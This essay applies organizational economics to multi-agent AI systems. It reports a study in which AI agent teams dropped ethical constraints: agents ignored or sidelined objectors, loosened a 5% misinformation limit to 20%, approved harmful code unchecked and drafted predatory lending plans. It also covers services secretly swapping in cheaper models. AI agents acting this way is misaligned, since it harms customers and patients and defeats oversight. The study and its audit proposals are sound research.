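The best-known early test of the M-form hypothesis gives it partial support. Armour and Teece (1978), in *Organizational Structure and Economic Performance*, studied petroleum companies from 1955 to 1973. While the M-form was spreading through the industry, companies that had it were more profitable. Once it had spread, Armour and Teece no longer found a difference.

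Williamson's theory can explain both findings, since a better structure gives a company an advantage only until its competitors copy it. But well-managed companies may have adopted the new structure first and been more profitable for other reasons. Armour and Teece called for more studies to show whether the result was general.

The history of General Motors is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Freeland argues that for most of the period from 1924 to 1970 the company deliberately broke the rule that division managers should stay out of strategy, because it needed their cooperation. The company entered its most profitable period while its owners and managers were fighting over control. In 1958 the owners and the general office imposed the textbook M-form. According to Freeland, this destroyed the arrangements that had secured the managers' consent, and led to resistance and eventually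 economic decline.

One company's history cannot settle the matter, and General Motors' decline may have had other causes. *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper and Henderson, 2014) discusses several, including the company's belief that it could divide expertise so that departments and levels of management shared little knowledge, and then make decisions by financial criteria.

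Freeland's mechanism requires managers who cooperate less when nobody consults them, and there is little reason to expect this of a sub-agent. Helper and Henderson's possible cause requires only that those who make related decisions know too little about one another's work, and an orchestrator can easily create that situation among sub-agents.

Divisions may also neglect what they share even when they know about it. De Motta and Ortega (2013) show in *Incentives, Capital Budgeting, and Organizational Structure* that managers who compete for funds may help other divisions too little. The M-form is then less attractive for a company whose products all depend on one strong brand, because no division is responsible for that brand.

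### Constraints that belong to no division

A simple calculation shows why a division might ignore a rule that matters to the whole firm. Suppose that breaking the rule raises the division's measured profit by *b* but costs the firm *c* in fines and lost customers. If the division bears a share *s* of that cost, its manager gains by breaking the rule whenever

*b* > *s* × *c*.

If ten divisions share the cost equally, *s* is 0.1. A violation that earns one division $2 million then looks worthwhile to its manager even if it costs the firm $15 million. To prevent this, headquarters has to make the division pay for the damage or have someone else enforce the rule.

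An AI agent may neglect such a rule without gaining anything by it. The agent works from its assignment and whatever else is in its context. If the orchestrator leaves a rule out of the assignment, the sub-agent will follow it only if training has made it do so anyway. Organizational economics therefore predicts that an AI system will tend to drop a constraint that is not part of any agent's task, unless some agent or person is responsible for upholding it. This prediction requires only that the agents divide the work and see different information.

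Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) recommend that AI developers learn from organization theory. In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, they use medical diagnosis as an example. A developer can give each agent a medical specialty and combine their opinions, or give each agent a few steps of a standard workflow. Specialist agents can debate a case, and the system can choose which of them to consult. A workflow makes it easier to find the step that went wrong and to enforce rules, because every case follows a predictable path.

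Xian and colleagues also propose a criterion for whether an organizational principle is useful. If *R* measures performance, a principle *H* is better than a baseline *H*₀ when the system *S* does better with it on average over a set of tasks:

E[*R*(*S*; *H*)] > E[*R*(*S*; *H*₀)].

Any flaw in *R* carries over to the criterion. If *R* counts only correct diagnoses, a structure could qualify as an improvement even if its agents fail to protect patients' privacy.

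Rules that developers train into a model should be less likely to get lost when work is divided, because every sub-agent has them regardless of what the orchestrator writes. We might also expect several well-trained agents to correct one another's lapses, and researchers have tested this directly.

### Single agents against AI organizations

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) compares single agents with groups built from the same model. It calls a group an AI Organization if its agents have different roles, communicate and work toward a common goal. The comparison used 12 tasks in which business success conflicts with ethics. The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced.

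Ten of the tasks were requests to a consulting firm, based on cases in which US federal agencies had penalized companies. In one, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25% and said that its most profitable customers included poorer households and some minority communities. (Countrywide Financial paid $335 million to settle a case about discriminatory lending.) The organization had managers, specialists such as a cost analyst, and interns who did jobs such as searching the web. They emailed one another, and a communication director wrote the proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and was told to simulate a discussion among them before writing its own proposal.

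The other two tasks were software projects, in which a project manager split the work among coding agents that had to approve one another's code. One was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract the most views, in a dataset where false stories tended to be more popular. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so treating fewer patients to save money risked missing more cases.

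For the consulting tasks, seven AI models graded each proposal on business value and ethics. The ethics score measured how well a proposal followed principles adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. Programs scored the software either by views and false articles or by cost and missed sepsis cases. All scores ran from 0 to 1 after scaling.

On average, the organizations did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents in both settings. In the consulting tasks, the gap in ethics was 0.483, nearly half the scale. In the lending task, one of the single agents refused to target vulnerable customers and proposed products that would improve their finances. One organization proposed looking for customers in postal areas with household incomes below $45,000, selling them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles, and preparing documents for the bank's defense against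 regulators.

Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a top ethics score, but this accounts for only about 22% of the gap. On the graders' original scale of 1 to 7, single agents led by 2.92 points with refusals included and by 2.27 without them.

People also found the organizations' proposals less ethical than the single agents'. Shen and colleagues asked human raters to judge 74 proposals without telling them which system had written each one. They told the raters to consider what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, and to give no credit for cautious wording. On average, the organizations scored 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. The AI graders gave the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85, so the AI graders may have somewhat exaggerated the gap. The human raters were not experts in ethics, and only one person rated each proposal.

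### How the constraint disappeared

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why the organizations did worse. In the consulting tasks, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, did their tasks without considering ethics. Single agents saw the whole problem and always discussed ethics explicitly.

Agents who received objections often carried on with their own tasks and left the objectors out of later emails. When an agent refused to take part, the others worked around it and the project continued. Some agents who saw the problem added ethical caveats or suggested compliance paperwork but left the harmful plan in place.

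The news task shows how a constraint can change as it passes between agents. The original instructions limited false articles to 5% of the list. One agent working alone repeated this limit in its documentation, but an organization of agents wrote 20% in its documentation. One agent in the organization also wrote that the system should reduce misinformation, but another agent's ranking code put articles with high misinformation scores first. The organization's list was 88% false and attracted 4.1 million views, while the single agent's list was 20% false and attracted 2.7 million.

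This may have been a misunderstanding, since the code would make sense if its author thought the list was for moderators looking for false stories. But in another run, the agent writing an evaluation script devised a strategy that maximized misinformation, and a second agent approved it despite having built a more balanced ranking system itself. Reviewers who approve work without properly checking it are a common problem in such systems.

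The organizations also wrote different kinds of software from single agents. On the news task, single agents wrote software that combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as filters for sensational keywords, in 30 of 50 runs, while the organizations' software relied on a language model alone in 37 of 50.

Shen and colleagues found that an organization's structure mattered less than its agents' instructions. They sampled 90 consulting organizations with 3 to 16 agents, some arranged in a hierarchy or around a central agent, others with no hierarchy or with random links. Hierarchies and central hubs slightly lowered both business and ethics scores. Organizations in which some agents had prompts telling them to ignore ethics had lower ethics scores. For every organization that mixed these agents with agents that lacked such prompts, there was another that did at least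 as well on both scores and better on one.

### Newer models and other developers

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, another model that is no longer current. The table gives the organization's score minus the single agent's.

| Task | Score | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | Business | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Consulting | Ethics | −0.483 | −0.045 |
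| News | Business | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| News | Ethics | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | Business | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| Sepsis | Ethics | −0.154 | −0.007 |

The gap between single agents and organizations almost disappeared in the consulting and sepsis tasks. In the news task, the new model raised the ethics scores of both by 0.213, so the gap did not change. Even in consulting, some organizations produced very unethical proposals for the tasks about a car plant and an election.

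A possible explanation is that a better model can recognize some problems from a small part of the work. An agent asked to estimate profits from repeatedly refinancing poor borrowers can recognize that something is wrong, but an agent that writes one component of a news ranking may not be able to tell how many false articles will reach the final list. The sepsis task fits this explanation less well, because missed cases also depend on the whole system. Still, anyone who writes rules for discharging patients can tell that a mistake may kill someone.

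The GPT models showed no clear ethics gap between single agents and organizations. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even when it worked alone, which left little room for an organization to do worse. GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, so its organizations were less effective than single agents. These models were not trained on Claude's constitution, so Shen and colleagues also graded them against OpenAI's published specification for them. By that standard, single agents did better in some tasks, such as the one about lending, but not in most.

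### How far the results support the economics

The agents in these experiments ran on the same model, shared a goal and did not compete for money or compute, so the results are not evidence for theories in which managers exaggerate or favor their own divisions. In Alonso and colleagues' model, managers who weigh both divisions' profits equally (λ = 1/2) share all their information, and no profit is lost.

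The results fit team theory and Chandler's account of the U-form better. A consulting organization with separate agents for costs, web searches and writing divides work by function, as a U-form does, and few of its agents see the whole proposal. The experiments provide less evidence about the M-form, which would give each group of agents a complete problem to solve.

The groups may also have scored lower on ethics because they pursued the business goal more effectively. In the software tasks, a system could not do as well as possible on both business and ethics, so greater success on business would tend to lower the ethics score. In the consulting tasks, groups worked for many rounds, while a single agent wrote one simulated discussion and a proposal. A single agent with as much computing time might have moved in the same direction. The transcripts are better evidence than the scores that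 constraints were lost, because they show agents ignoring objections and writing code that contradicts the system's stated aim. But they do not show how much of the gap each cause explains.

A direct test would hold the model, number of agents and token budget fixed and vary only whether each assignment includes the constraint. If the gap closed when every agent had the constraint in its context, the economic explanation would be much stronger. Shen and colleagues leave monitor agents and constraints on the whole organization to future work.

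### Who should hold a global constraint

Some constraints apply to each part of the work separately. For example, if a report must not include personal data, the orchestrator can copy that rule into every assignment, and each sub-agent can check its own work. The orchestrator should copy such rules word for word, because a paraphrase can change a limit of 5% to 20%.

Other constraints apply only to the total. If at most 5% of the articles on a list of 50 may be false, the list can include two false ones. Five agents choosing ten articles each can't divide that allowance equally. An agent that allows itself one false article may think it has been careful, but if all five do so, the list has five false articles, or 10%. An orchestrator could assign the whole allowance to one or two agents, but it is simpler to have someone check the combined list. The same applies to a spending limit, or to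 the total risk from many small changes to a program.

That job should go to a unit that sees the original instructions and the finished work. The orchestrator sees both, but it also has to divide the task and get it done, much like the executives in Chandler's U-form firms who had no time for strategy. A separate agent or person can concentrate on the constraint, as the technical and financial staff did in an M-form firm's general office.

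The unit responsible for a constraint also needs the power to stop the work. In the consulting experiments, agents recognized the ethical problem and told their colleagues, but the colleagues could ignore them. An operator could send such objections directly to the responsible unit and block any release until that unit has answered them. Mistaken objections would sometimes delay good proposals, so the operator should reserve this power for constraints important enough to justify the delay.

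## Charging one agent for another's work

Headquarters can also influence its divisions without telling them what to do, by charging each one a transfer price for what it takes from the others. If a car company's engine division supplies its truck division, the transfer price is revenue for the engine division and a cost for the truck division. The payment only moves money within the company, but the price affects the company's total profit by changing how many engines the truck division orders.

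In most multi-agent AI systems, agents do not charge each other for their work, so an orchestrator has no reason other than its instructions to stop ordering more.

### Hirshleifer's rule

The standard answer to what the price should be comes from Hirshleifer's *On the Economics of Transfer Pricing* (1956). Let *R*(*q*) be the value of *q* units to the division that uses them, and *C*(*q*) the supplier's cost of making them. The firm gains *R*(*q*) − *C*(*q*), which is largest when one more unit would add exactly as much value as cost:

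*R*′(*q*) = *C*′(*q*).

A user who pays *t* per unit keeps ordering until another unit is worth only *t*, so that *R*′(*q*) = *t*. The user therefore orders the quantity that is best for the firm if *t* equals the supplier's marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit.

If the supplier can also sell its product in a competitive outside market, the transfer price should be the market price. As Baldenius explains in *Internal Pricing* (2008), the market price is still a marginal cost in a broad sense, because the firm could have sold each unit it uses internally.

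Suppose a search agent supplies checked facts to a writing agent. Each fact costs 2 credits to find, and the marginal value of facts to the writer is 10 − *q*, where *q* is the number supplied. The best quantity is 8, where the marginal value equals the cost of 2. Those 8 facts are worth 48 credits and cost 16, which leaves a surplus of 32.

Now suppose the supplier sets its own price to maximize profit. At a price of *t* it sells 10 − *t* facts and earns (*t* − 2)(10 − *t*), which is highest when *t* is 6. The writer then buys only 4 facts. In a third case, an accountant sets the price at 5 by adding 3 credits for overhead, such as equipment the firm has already paid for.

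| Price | Facts bought | Supplier's profit | Writer's gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (marginal cost) | 8 | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 (with overhead) | 5 | 15 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| 6 (supplier's choice) | 4 | 16 | 8 | 24 |

If the price includes overhead, the firm loses 4.5 credits here, because the writer goes without facts that were worth more than 2 credits. But overhead belongs in the price in some cases. *Capacity Rights Full Cost Transfer Pricing* analyzes firms whose divisions also decide how much capacity to acquire, and finds that some prices covering the full cost lead to efficient choices of both capacity and output. An operator who hasn't yet decided how many machines to rent can still avoid the rent, so the rent should count as a cost of that decision.

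### Why firms do not simply apply the rule

Baldenius considers Hirshleifer's result of limited practical value because headquarters usually doesn't know the marginal cost of each product. Actual costs are often hard to verify, so many firms base the price on an estimate made in advance. The supplying division often provides or influences that estimate, and it has a reason to exaggerate, since it makes no profit at the right price, as the table shows, and most firms judge its manager mainly by profit.

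Firms therefore choose a method of setting prices and leave the prices to the divisions. The method may be to base prices on reported costs, let the managers negotiate them, or match outside market prices.

### Reported costs and negotiation

If nobody can dispute the supplier's reported cost, the supplier has a monopoly. In *Negotiated versus Cost-Based Transfer Pricing* (1999), Baldenius, Reichelstein and Sahay prove that the quantity traded is then exactly half the best quantity if the user's marginal value is a straight line, as in the example.

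Two managers who know each other's costs and values can negotiate instead. They will agree to trade 8 facts, since that gives them the most to share. But they may invest too little. Suppose the supplier could spend 6 to reduce its unit cost from 2 to 1. The best quantity would rise to 9 and the surplus to 40.5, a gain of 8.5, so the firm would come out 2.5 ahead. If the managers split the surplus equally, however, the supplier gets only 4.25 of the gain, so it will not invest. Economists call this the hold-up problem, in which one party pays for an investment and the other bargains for part of the return.

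A supplier who sets its own price keeps all of its profit but sells fewer units. Its profit would rise from 16 to 20.25, also a gain of 4.25. Baldenius and colleagues show that the two effects cancel out exactly when marginal value is a straight line. Negotiation is then better overall, because it gets the quantity right.

The user, here the writer, can invest too. If the writer could make each fact worth 1 credit more, the surplus would again rise by 8.5, and negotiation would give the writer half of that. But a supplier that sets the price would then raise it from 6 to 6.5, and the writer would keep only 2.125. If the supplier can't exaggerate its costs by much, however, pricing by reported cost lets the writer keep nearly the whole gain and does better than negotiation.

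Negotiation also works less well when managers have private information, because the supplier has reason to overstate its cost and the user has reason to understate what the trade is worth to it. They may then fail to agree on a trade that would benefit the firm. Baldenius recommends a method that gives more bargaining power to the side with more private information and more valuable opportunities to invest.

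One remedy for hold-up is to judge managers partly by the whole firm's profit. This exposes them to risks they don't control, and Holmström and Tirole's *Transfer Pricing and Organizational Form* (1991) works out how to weight the division's results against the firm's. AI agents have no income at risk, so an operator could score them on the whole system's results without compensating them for the risk. But such a score is a poor measure of what each agent contributed.

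### Prices from an outside market

*External and Internal Pricing in Multidivisional Firms* (Baldenius and Reichelstein, 2006) reports that between 30% and 45% of firms in several surveys used market prices for internal trade. Market prices work well if the outside market is competitive, but firms often make a part themselves because no such market exists. If the supplying division is the only seller, it can set a high outside price to charge more inside the firm. A manager at one chemical company complained that the supplying division was not looking for more outside customers, because extra sales would have lowered both the outside and internal prices.

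Many firms therefore give their own divisions a discount. Baldenius and Reichelstein show that a suitable discount raises total profit if the supplier is working at full capacity. If the supplier has spare capacity, a discount may do harm, because the supplier may raise its outside price to make up for it.

Some economists doubt that internal prices can ever do what market prices do. In *The Visible Hand, The Invisible Hand and Efficiency*, Goldman and Gorton (2000) argue that a market price can contain information about how hard each side worked, because two companies have to agree on it before they can trade. Inside a firm, a part moves to the next division whether or not the managers agree on a price. Headquarters would lose money by stopping production, so it can't credibly threaten to, and the managers have no reason to report informative prices.

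In *Bringing The Market Inside The Firm?*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) compare employees with outside contractors who develop something useful that their contracts did not mention. A contractor can refuse to hand it over without further payment, but an employee cannot, because the firm already owns it. The firm can promise the employee a bonus, but it will be tempted to break the promise, and they prove that no such promise can exactly reproduce what the contractor would have earned. They add that firms can sometimes do better than markets, since contractors may waste effort making their work attractive to other buyers.

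Both proofs assume that subordinates want to be paid, so they do not apply directly to sub-agents that belong to one operator. The operator can also commit itself more easily than an employer, for example by having software block a transfer until the agents agree on a price. But that price would depend only on what the agents know. If they both overestimate the value of a finding, no outside buyer will offer less for it.

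Tokens are sold on a real market. OpenRouter, a platform that sells access to many companies' models, processed 27 trillion tokens a week by March 2026, up from 0.4 trillion in December 2024, according to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* by He, Chen and colleagues (2026). An operator can therefore look up the price of a model's tokens but can't look up the value of a sub-agent's conclusion.

### Internal markets with special rules

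Some firms have let their units trade with one another at changing prices. *Internal Markets for Supply Chain Capacity Allocation* (McAdams and Malone, 2005) describes how British Petroleum gave each business unit a target for reducing greenhouse gas emissions and let the units buy and sell permits. Units that could cut emissions cheaply cut more and sold their spare permits. At Hewlett-Packard, employees traded predictions about printer sales, and the predictions were often more accurate than the marketing department's forecasts.

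McAdams and Malone prove that an internal market maximizes the firm's profit under certain conditions. For example, production must have no fixed costs, one unit's sales must not affect another's revenue, and the participants must make every profitable trade.

Fixed costs can easily make worthwhile work unprofitable for the agent that does it. Suppose the search agent in the earlier example first has to build an index that costs 20 credits. The index is worth building because using it creates a surplus of 32. But the agent can earn at most 16 by charging a single price per fact, so it would lose money. McAdams and Malone propose asking all participants what production is worth to them. Anyone whose answer changes the decision would pay for the resulting loss to the others. Headquarters could also order the agent to build the index.

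They suggest several other remedies that an ordinary market could not use. The firm can base a monopolist manager's pay on the whole firm's profit. It can discourage price-fixing by comparing managers with their peers, because a manager who holds back supply to raise the price helps competitors more than himself. It can also tax trades that harm other units.

These remedies could carry over to AI agents if an operator uses scores to train or select them, since the operator decides what the scores reward. The tax would be the hardest to apply, because the operator has to know how much harm each trade does. McAdams and Malone propose that the firm find the best rate by adjusting it and seeing how profit changes. That might work for sales, which are frequent and easy to count, but to use it for leaks of patient data, the operator would have to wait for leaks to happen.

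### Markets made of programs

Computer scientists built internal markets for software long before language models existed. In the 1980s, John Holland designed a system in which simple rules bid for the right to post messages on a shared board. Payments passed backward along a chain of rules, in a scheme called the bucket brigade. In the 1990s, Eric Baum developed the idea further in the Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek and described in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*.

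Each program in a Hayek machine has a bid and a condition under which it can act. At every step, the highest bidder among the eligible programs acts and pays its bid to the program that acted before it. Suppose three programs act in turn, with bids of 3, 5 and 8, and the last one earns a reward of 10 by completing the task. The first pays 3 to the system and receives 5, the second pays 5 and receives 8, and the third pays 8 and receives 10. Their profits are 2, 3 and 2. A program makes money only if the next program pays more than it did, so the bids become estimates of how much reward the work done so far will lead to.

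Baum's machine learned to solve harder block-stacking puzzles than any earlier learning algorithm had, according to *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum 1999). But it needed rewards for partial progress to solve such puzzles in general.

In the early markets, payments could create money, so programs could get rich by trading with one another without doing anything useful. Property rights were also weak, so a program could profit from work it hadn't paid for. Later designers added rules to fix both flaws. Useless programs also accumulated, so early Hayek machines charged every program a small tax and removed those that ran out of money. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* describes a later version in which successful programs could create new ones, give them starting money and take a share of their profits.

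In *Economy of Minds* (2026), Qi, Qu and colleagues rebuilt the Hayek machine with language models. The agents all ran on the same model with fixed weights and differed only in their prompts. Each had a fixed bid and paid rent from its balance. The system deleted agents that went bankrupt. It wrote new prompts by varying those of rich agents and revising those of agents that had failed.

In one test, agents that could write only about 128 tokens at a time solved competition mathematics problems. Their accuracy rose from 15.9% to 57.0% with Llama-3.1-8B, a small, long-superseded model with a published score of 51.9% without the token limit. Accuracy reached only about 47% when the hard training problems came first. In a finance test, agents with one tool each improved from 45% to 60%, while a single agent with all four tools scored 45%.

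These prices work even though the model has no use for money, because the system removes prompts that lose money and keeps those that make a profit. But Qi and colleagues switch off all payments once training ends, so their market is a way to develop a team of agents, not to oversee one at work. It could also harm oversight. If the reward ignores a certain kind of error, an agent that stops work to report such errors earns nothing for it and may go bankrupt.

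### Tokens as an internal price

The software that runs AI agents counts the tokens they use, so an operator knows the cost of a sub-agent's work better than most firms know their divisions' costs. This favors cost-based prices by Baldenius and colleagues' reasoning, since the supplier can't exaggerate its costs much. A sub-agent also doesn't need to make a profit, so in the example the operator can set the price at 2 and the search agent will still do the work. Hirshleifer's rule is therefore easier to apply to AI agents than to the firms it was meant for.

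The rule also works only if the user responds to the price. An operator can make the cost of each search part of the orchestrator's task, or give the orchestrator a fixed budget. In Malenfant's game, some models responded to the payoffs almost exactly as predicted, but Fable 5 did not. The orchestrator also has to estimate the value of another search before seeing the result, which may be difficult.

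He et al. describe tokens as an input to production, a unit of account and a medium of exchange. The first two descriptions fit well. The third is doubtful because a token is used up once a model has produced it, so a seller can't spend it the way it could spend money. Tokens also differ in cost and usefulness. A small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a large model that answers briefly, so operators should compare costs in money, using each model's rate per token.

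A price based on the supplier's tokens leaves out the cost of reading its output. If 50 agents each read a 2,000-token summary, they use 100,000 tokens in total, which may be more than the supplier used to produce it. He et al. treat such communication as a transaction cost inside the system. An operator could include this cost in the price, which would give the supplying agent's designers a reason to keep its reports short.

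### Hidden models and hidden effort

A token count measures the amount of an agent's work but not its quality. An outside company that supplies the agent may save money by using a cheaper model or less reasoning. Sreenivas and Larson calculated what share of the result's value a client would have to pay before the supplier chose the better of two models. On mathematics problems, the share was 37% for a pair of Llama models and 73% for a pair of DeepSeek models. For a third pair it was over 100%, so no share would have been enough. These figures are only illustrations, because Sreenivas and Larson chose the models' relative costs, in most cases so that a switch would occur.

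Whether the client should pay for the better model depends on the pair of models. With the fitted numbers for the Llama pair, a client who pays a 37% share for the better model keeps the equivalent of about 45 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 37 points if it pays the best share for the weaker model. For the DeepSeek pair, the client would keep only 21 points by paying 73% for the better model, but 38 by paying about 29% for the weaker one. That client should openly choose the weaker model. A supplier does harm when it charges for the better model and secretly uses the weaker one.

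*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes one test that estimates how often a service substitutes another model. The test estimated 53% when the service replaced the model completely and 4% when the service used the right model with a slightly different randomness setting. It distinguished the two cases but greatly underestimated the complete substitution.

A supplier can make detection harder by substituting a cheaper model for only a few requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) identifies this as the hard, economically relevant case, since the supplier saves money while most answers stay the same. Outside auditors usually see only what an ordinary user sees. Tests based on output alone are often not robust to realistic forms of substitution, according to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026).

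An operator that runs all the agents doesn't have this problem, because it can see in its own logs which model answered each request. The operator still has to find out whether each answer was good.

### When to charge and when to instruct

Prices are most useful when the operator knows what something costs but not how much of it each agent needs, as with searches, computing time and access to a paid database. The operator can set a price for each and let the agents decide how much to use, as long as the operator can check the quality and one agent's use does little harm to others.

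Direct instructions are better for work whose benefits go mostly to someone else. Suppose a coding agent has to pay for security reviews from its own budget. If it aims to finish its task within that budget, it will buy too few, because security flaws mostly harm other people. The operator should require the reviews and pay for them separately. It should also give direct instructions for shared resources with high fixed costs, such as the index, and for rules that apply to the whole system.

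Even where transfer prices work, divisions of a firm also argue about quality and missed deadlines, according to *The Contractual Governance of Transactions within Firms*, and the price usually provides no way to resolve these disputes. Many firms therefore write formal contracts between their own units, even when no court would enforce them. In a dataset of 102 multinationals, every firm did so for at least some transactions. The contracts clarify what each unit has promised and make it more likely to keep the promise.

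The first benefit should carry over to AI agents. A written assignment can specify the model, the amount of checking and the form of the result, and a reviewer can later compare the work with it. The second benefit is less certain, because a sub-agent has no reputation to lose by breaking a promise.

### What a record of charges shows an auditor

A record of internal charges shows which agents used one another's work, when they used it and how much they were charged. If the final report relies on a database search but the record contains no charge for one, an auditor should ask where the data came from. The record can also show that many agents relied on the same source, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

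Charges can sometimes prove that an agent did not do its job. Reviewing 40,000 tokens of code requires reading at least that many, so a reviewer that was charged for reading only 3,000 can't have reviewed all of it. A high enough charge doesn't prove that the agent did its job, because it can load the whole program into its context and approve it without checking anything. An unusually low charge may also mean that the agent found a quicker method, so the auditor has to look at the work itself before deciding.

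The record is reliable only if the operator's own software does the counting and the agents cannot edit the counts. An outside supplier that reports its own token use could misstate it, much as a division can misstate its costs. The operator can keep such a record without charging agents, by logging what each transfer would have cost.

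## Sharing out compute among competing agents

An operator who charges for compute lets the agents decide how much to use. If the total is fixed, someone has to decide which agents get it. Firms have the same problem with money. Headquarters divides it among divisions, a process economists call an internal capital market. The divisions compete for headquarters' approval rather than trading with one another.

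Economists disagree about whether headquarters moves money to the best projects or tends to give weak divisions too much.

### Picking winners

Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, argued that headquarters can create value even if it can't raise any extra money for its divisions. Headquarters can take money from one division and give it to another, a right that a bank lacks over the businesses it lends to. Stein called the use of this right winner-picking.

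Suppose an operator has 60 units of compute and two agents that are trying different approaches to a problem. Each unit yields 1.5 units of value with the better approach and 1.1 with the worse one. An equal split yields

30 × 1.5 + 30 × 1.1 = 78.

Giving everything to the better approach yields 90, and giving everything to the worse one yields 66. If the operator ranks the two correctly with probability *r*, picking a winner yields on average

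90*r* + 66(1 − *r*) = 66 + 24*r*.

This is more than 78 only if *r* is above one half. An operator who picks by coin toss is right half the time, so random mistakes reduce the benefit of picking but never make it worse than an equal split. Picking does harm only if something makes the worse approach look like the better one.

The operator has to pick more accurately if extra compute becomes less useful. Suppose each approach yields 0.2 less per unit after its first 30 units. An equal split still yields 78, but the better approach now yields 84 with all the compute and the worse one yields 60. Picking yields 60 + 24*r* on average, so the operator has to be right three quarters of the time to match the equal split. This is probably the more realistic case for AI agents, since accuracy usually levels off as a model uses more tokens.

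Stein's model also implies that an internal capital market may work better when headquarters oversees a small, focused set of projects, because similar projects are easier to compare. In Maskin and colleagues' model, managers are likewise easier to compare when their luck is closely correlated.

### Why weak divisions might get too much

*The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (Scharfstein and Stein, 2000) gives the best-known explanation of why a chief executive may favor weak divisions when allocating capital. This favoritism is puzzling because a chief executive who wants a large empire should also want a valuable one. The paper explains it with two principal-agent problems, one between the chief executive and the division managers and another between investors and the chief executive.

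In their model, division managers can spend time on their work or on improving their outside job prospects, for example by giving speeches at industry conferences. Managers get some personal satisfaction from output, and an hour away from a weak division reduces output less, so managers of weak divisions spend more time on their job prospects. They also expect smaller budgets, which gives them less reason to stay. The chief executive therefore has to offer them something extra.

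The extra could be cash. But in the model, the chief executive can spend any cash left over on things such as travel, and gets only a small personal benefit from the firm's output. The chief executive therefore chooses wages *w* and investments to maximize

φ(*Y*₁ + *Y*₂) − *w*₁ − *w*₂,

where *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are the divisions' outputs and φ is well below 1. Investors would want φ to be 1. Suppose φ is 0.05 and a manager will leave without an extra 4 in wages or something equally attractive. If moving investment from the strong division would keep the manager but cost the firm 20 in output, the chief executive loses only 1 by doing so, and saves the 4 in cash.

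This works only if the divisions differ in strength. The manager of a strong division likes the job enough to put up with a smaller budget. If both divisions are weak, taking money from one to satisfy the other's manager makes the first manager want to leave, so the chief executive pays both managers in cash and divides the investment efficiently.

Rajan, Servaes and Zingales (2000), in *The Cost of Diversity*, derive a similar prediction from power struggles inside the firm. When divisions have similar resources and opportunities, money goes to those with better opportunities. As the differences grow, money can flow to the least efficient division. According to Scharfstein and Stein, headquarters in this model sends it there deliberately, because a weak division with more capital cooperates better with the others.

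### Lobbying and padded requests

Competition for money can be wasteful even if headquarters divides it correctly. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts used the term "influence activities" for what people in an organization do to sway its decisions in their favor. With Margaret Meyer, they showed in 1992 that these activities are a bigger problem in divisions with poor prospects, whose managers try to persuade headquarters not to shrink them. Scharfstein and Stein point out that in this model the managers' efforts don't change how much any division gets, so the firm loses only the time managers spend on them.

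Managers may also ask for more than a project needs. In Milton Harris and Artur Raviv's 1996 analysis, headquarters gives each manager a spending limit and may investigate anyone who asks to exceed it. Because investigations are expensive, headquarters doesn't investigate every request. As a result, it gives too little to very productive projects and too much to unproductive ones.

A simple example shows how investigations deter padding. Suppose a project needs either 40 or 80 units, but its manager enjoys spending and would always like 80. Headquarters investigates requests for 80 with probability *p* and cancels the project if it finds padding. A manager who needs only 40 gains 40 by getting away with it and loses 40 by getting caught, so honesty is at least as attractive if

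40*p* ≥ 40(1 − *p*),

or if headquarters investigates at least half the time. The threat works because the manager wants the money and can predict the consequences of lying. It does nothing about a manager who sincerely believes that the project needs 80.

### Evidence from diversified companies

Headquarters moves money between divisions. Owen Lamont (1997) studied the non-oil businesses of American oil companies after the oil price collapsed in 1986. Cheaper oil does not make a department store, for example, a worse investment, yet these businesses cut their investment compared with others in their industries. The cuts were concentrated in businesses that the rest of the company had subsidized the year before. This shows that divisions depend on a common pool of money, but it does not show whether headquarters divides it well.

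Economists usually judge investment by comparing it with Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. A high Q suggests that investors see good opportunities. Ozbas and Scharfstein (2010), in *Evidence on the Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, compared conglomerates' divisions in unrelated industries with independent companies matched on industry, year, size, age and profitability. The divisions' investment responded less to Q than the independent companies' investment did, mainly because divisions in high-Q industries invested less than their independent counterparts. The difference was greater where top managers owned little of the firm, as Scharfstein and Stein's theory predicts.

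An earlier study, Scharfstein's *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II*, followed 165 conglomerates from 1979. Compared with independent companies, their divisions invested too little in high-Q industries and too much in low-Q ones. Misallocating capital this way gives investors a reason to break up a company. By 1994, only 53 of the 165 were still independent, diversified conglomerates, 55 had sold unrelated divisions to focus on a core business, and 57 had been bought or, in two cases, liquidated.

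Rajan and colleagues tested their theory on diversified American firms from 1979 to 1993. Firms whose divisions had more varied opportunities misallocated more investment and had lower stock market values. On average, diversified firms were worth 9.6% less than comparable single-business firms, according to NBER's *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment*.

*Resource Allocation within Firms and Financial Market Dislocation* (2014) finds that headquarters treated the weaker division as if it were 12% more productive than it was and the stronger one as if 9% less productive. But during the financial crisis, when outside money was scarce, internal capital markets offset between 16% and 30% of the stress.

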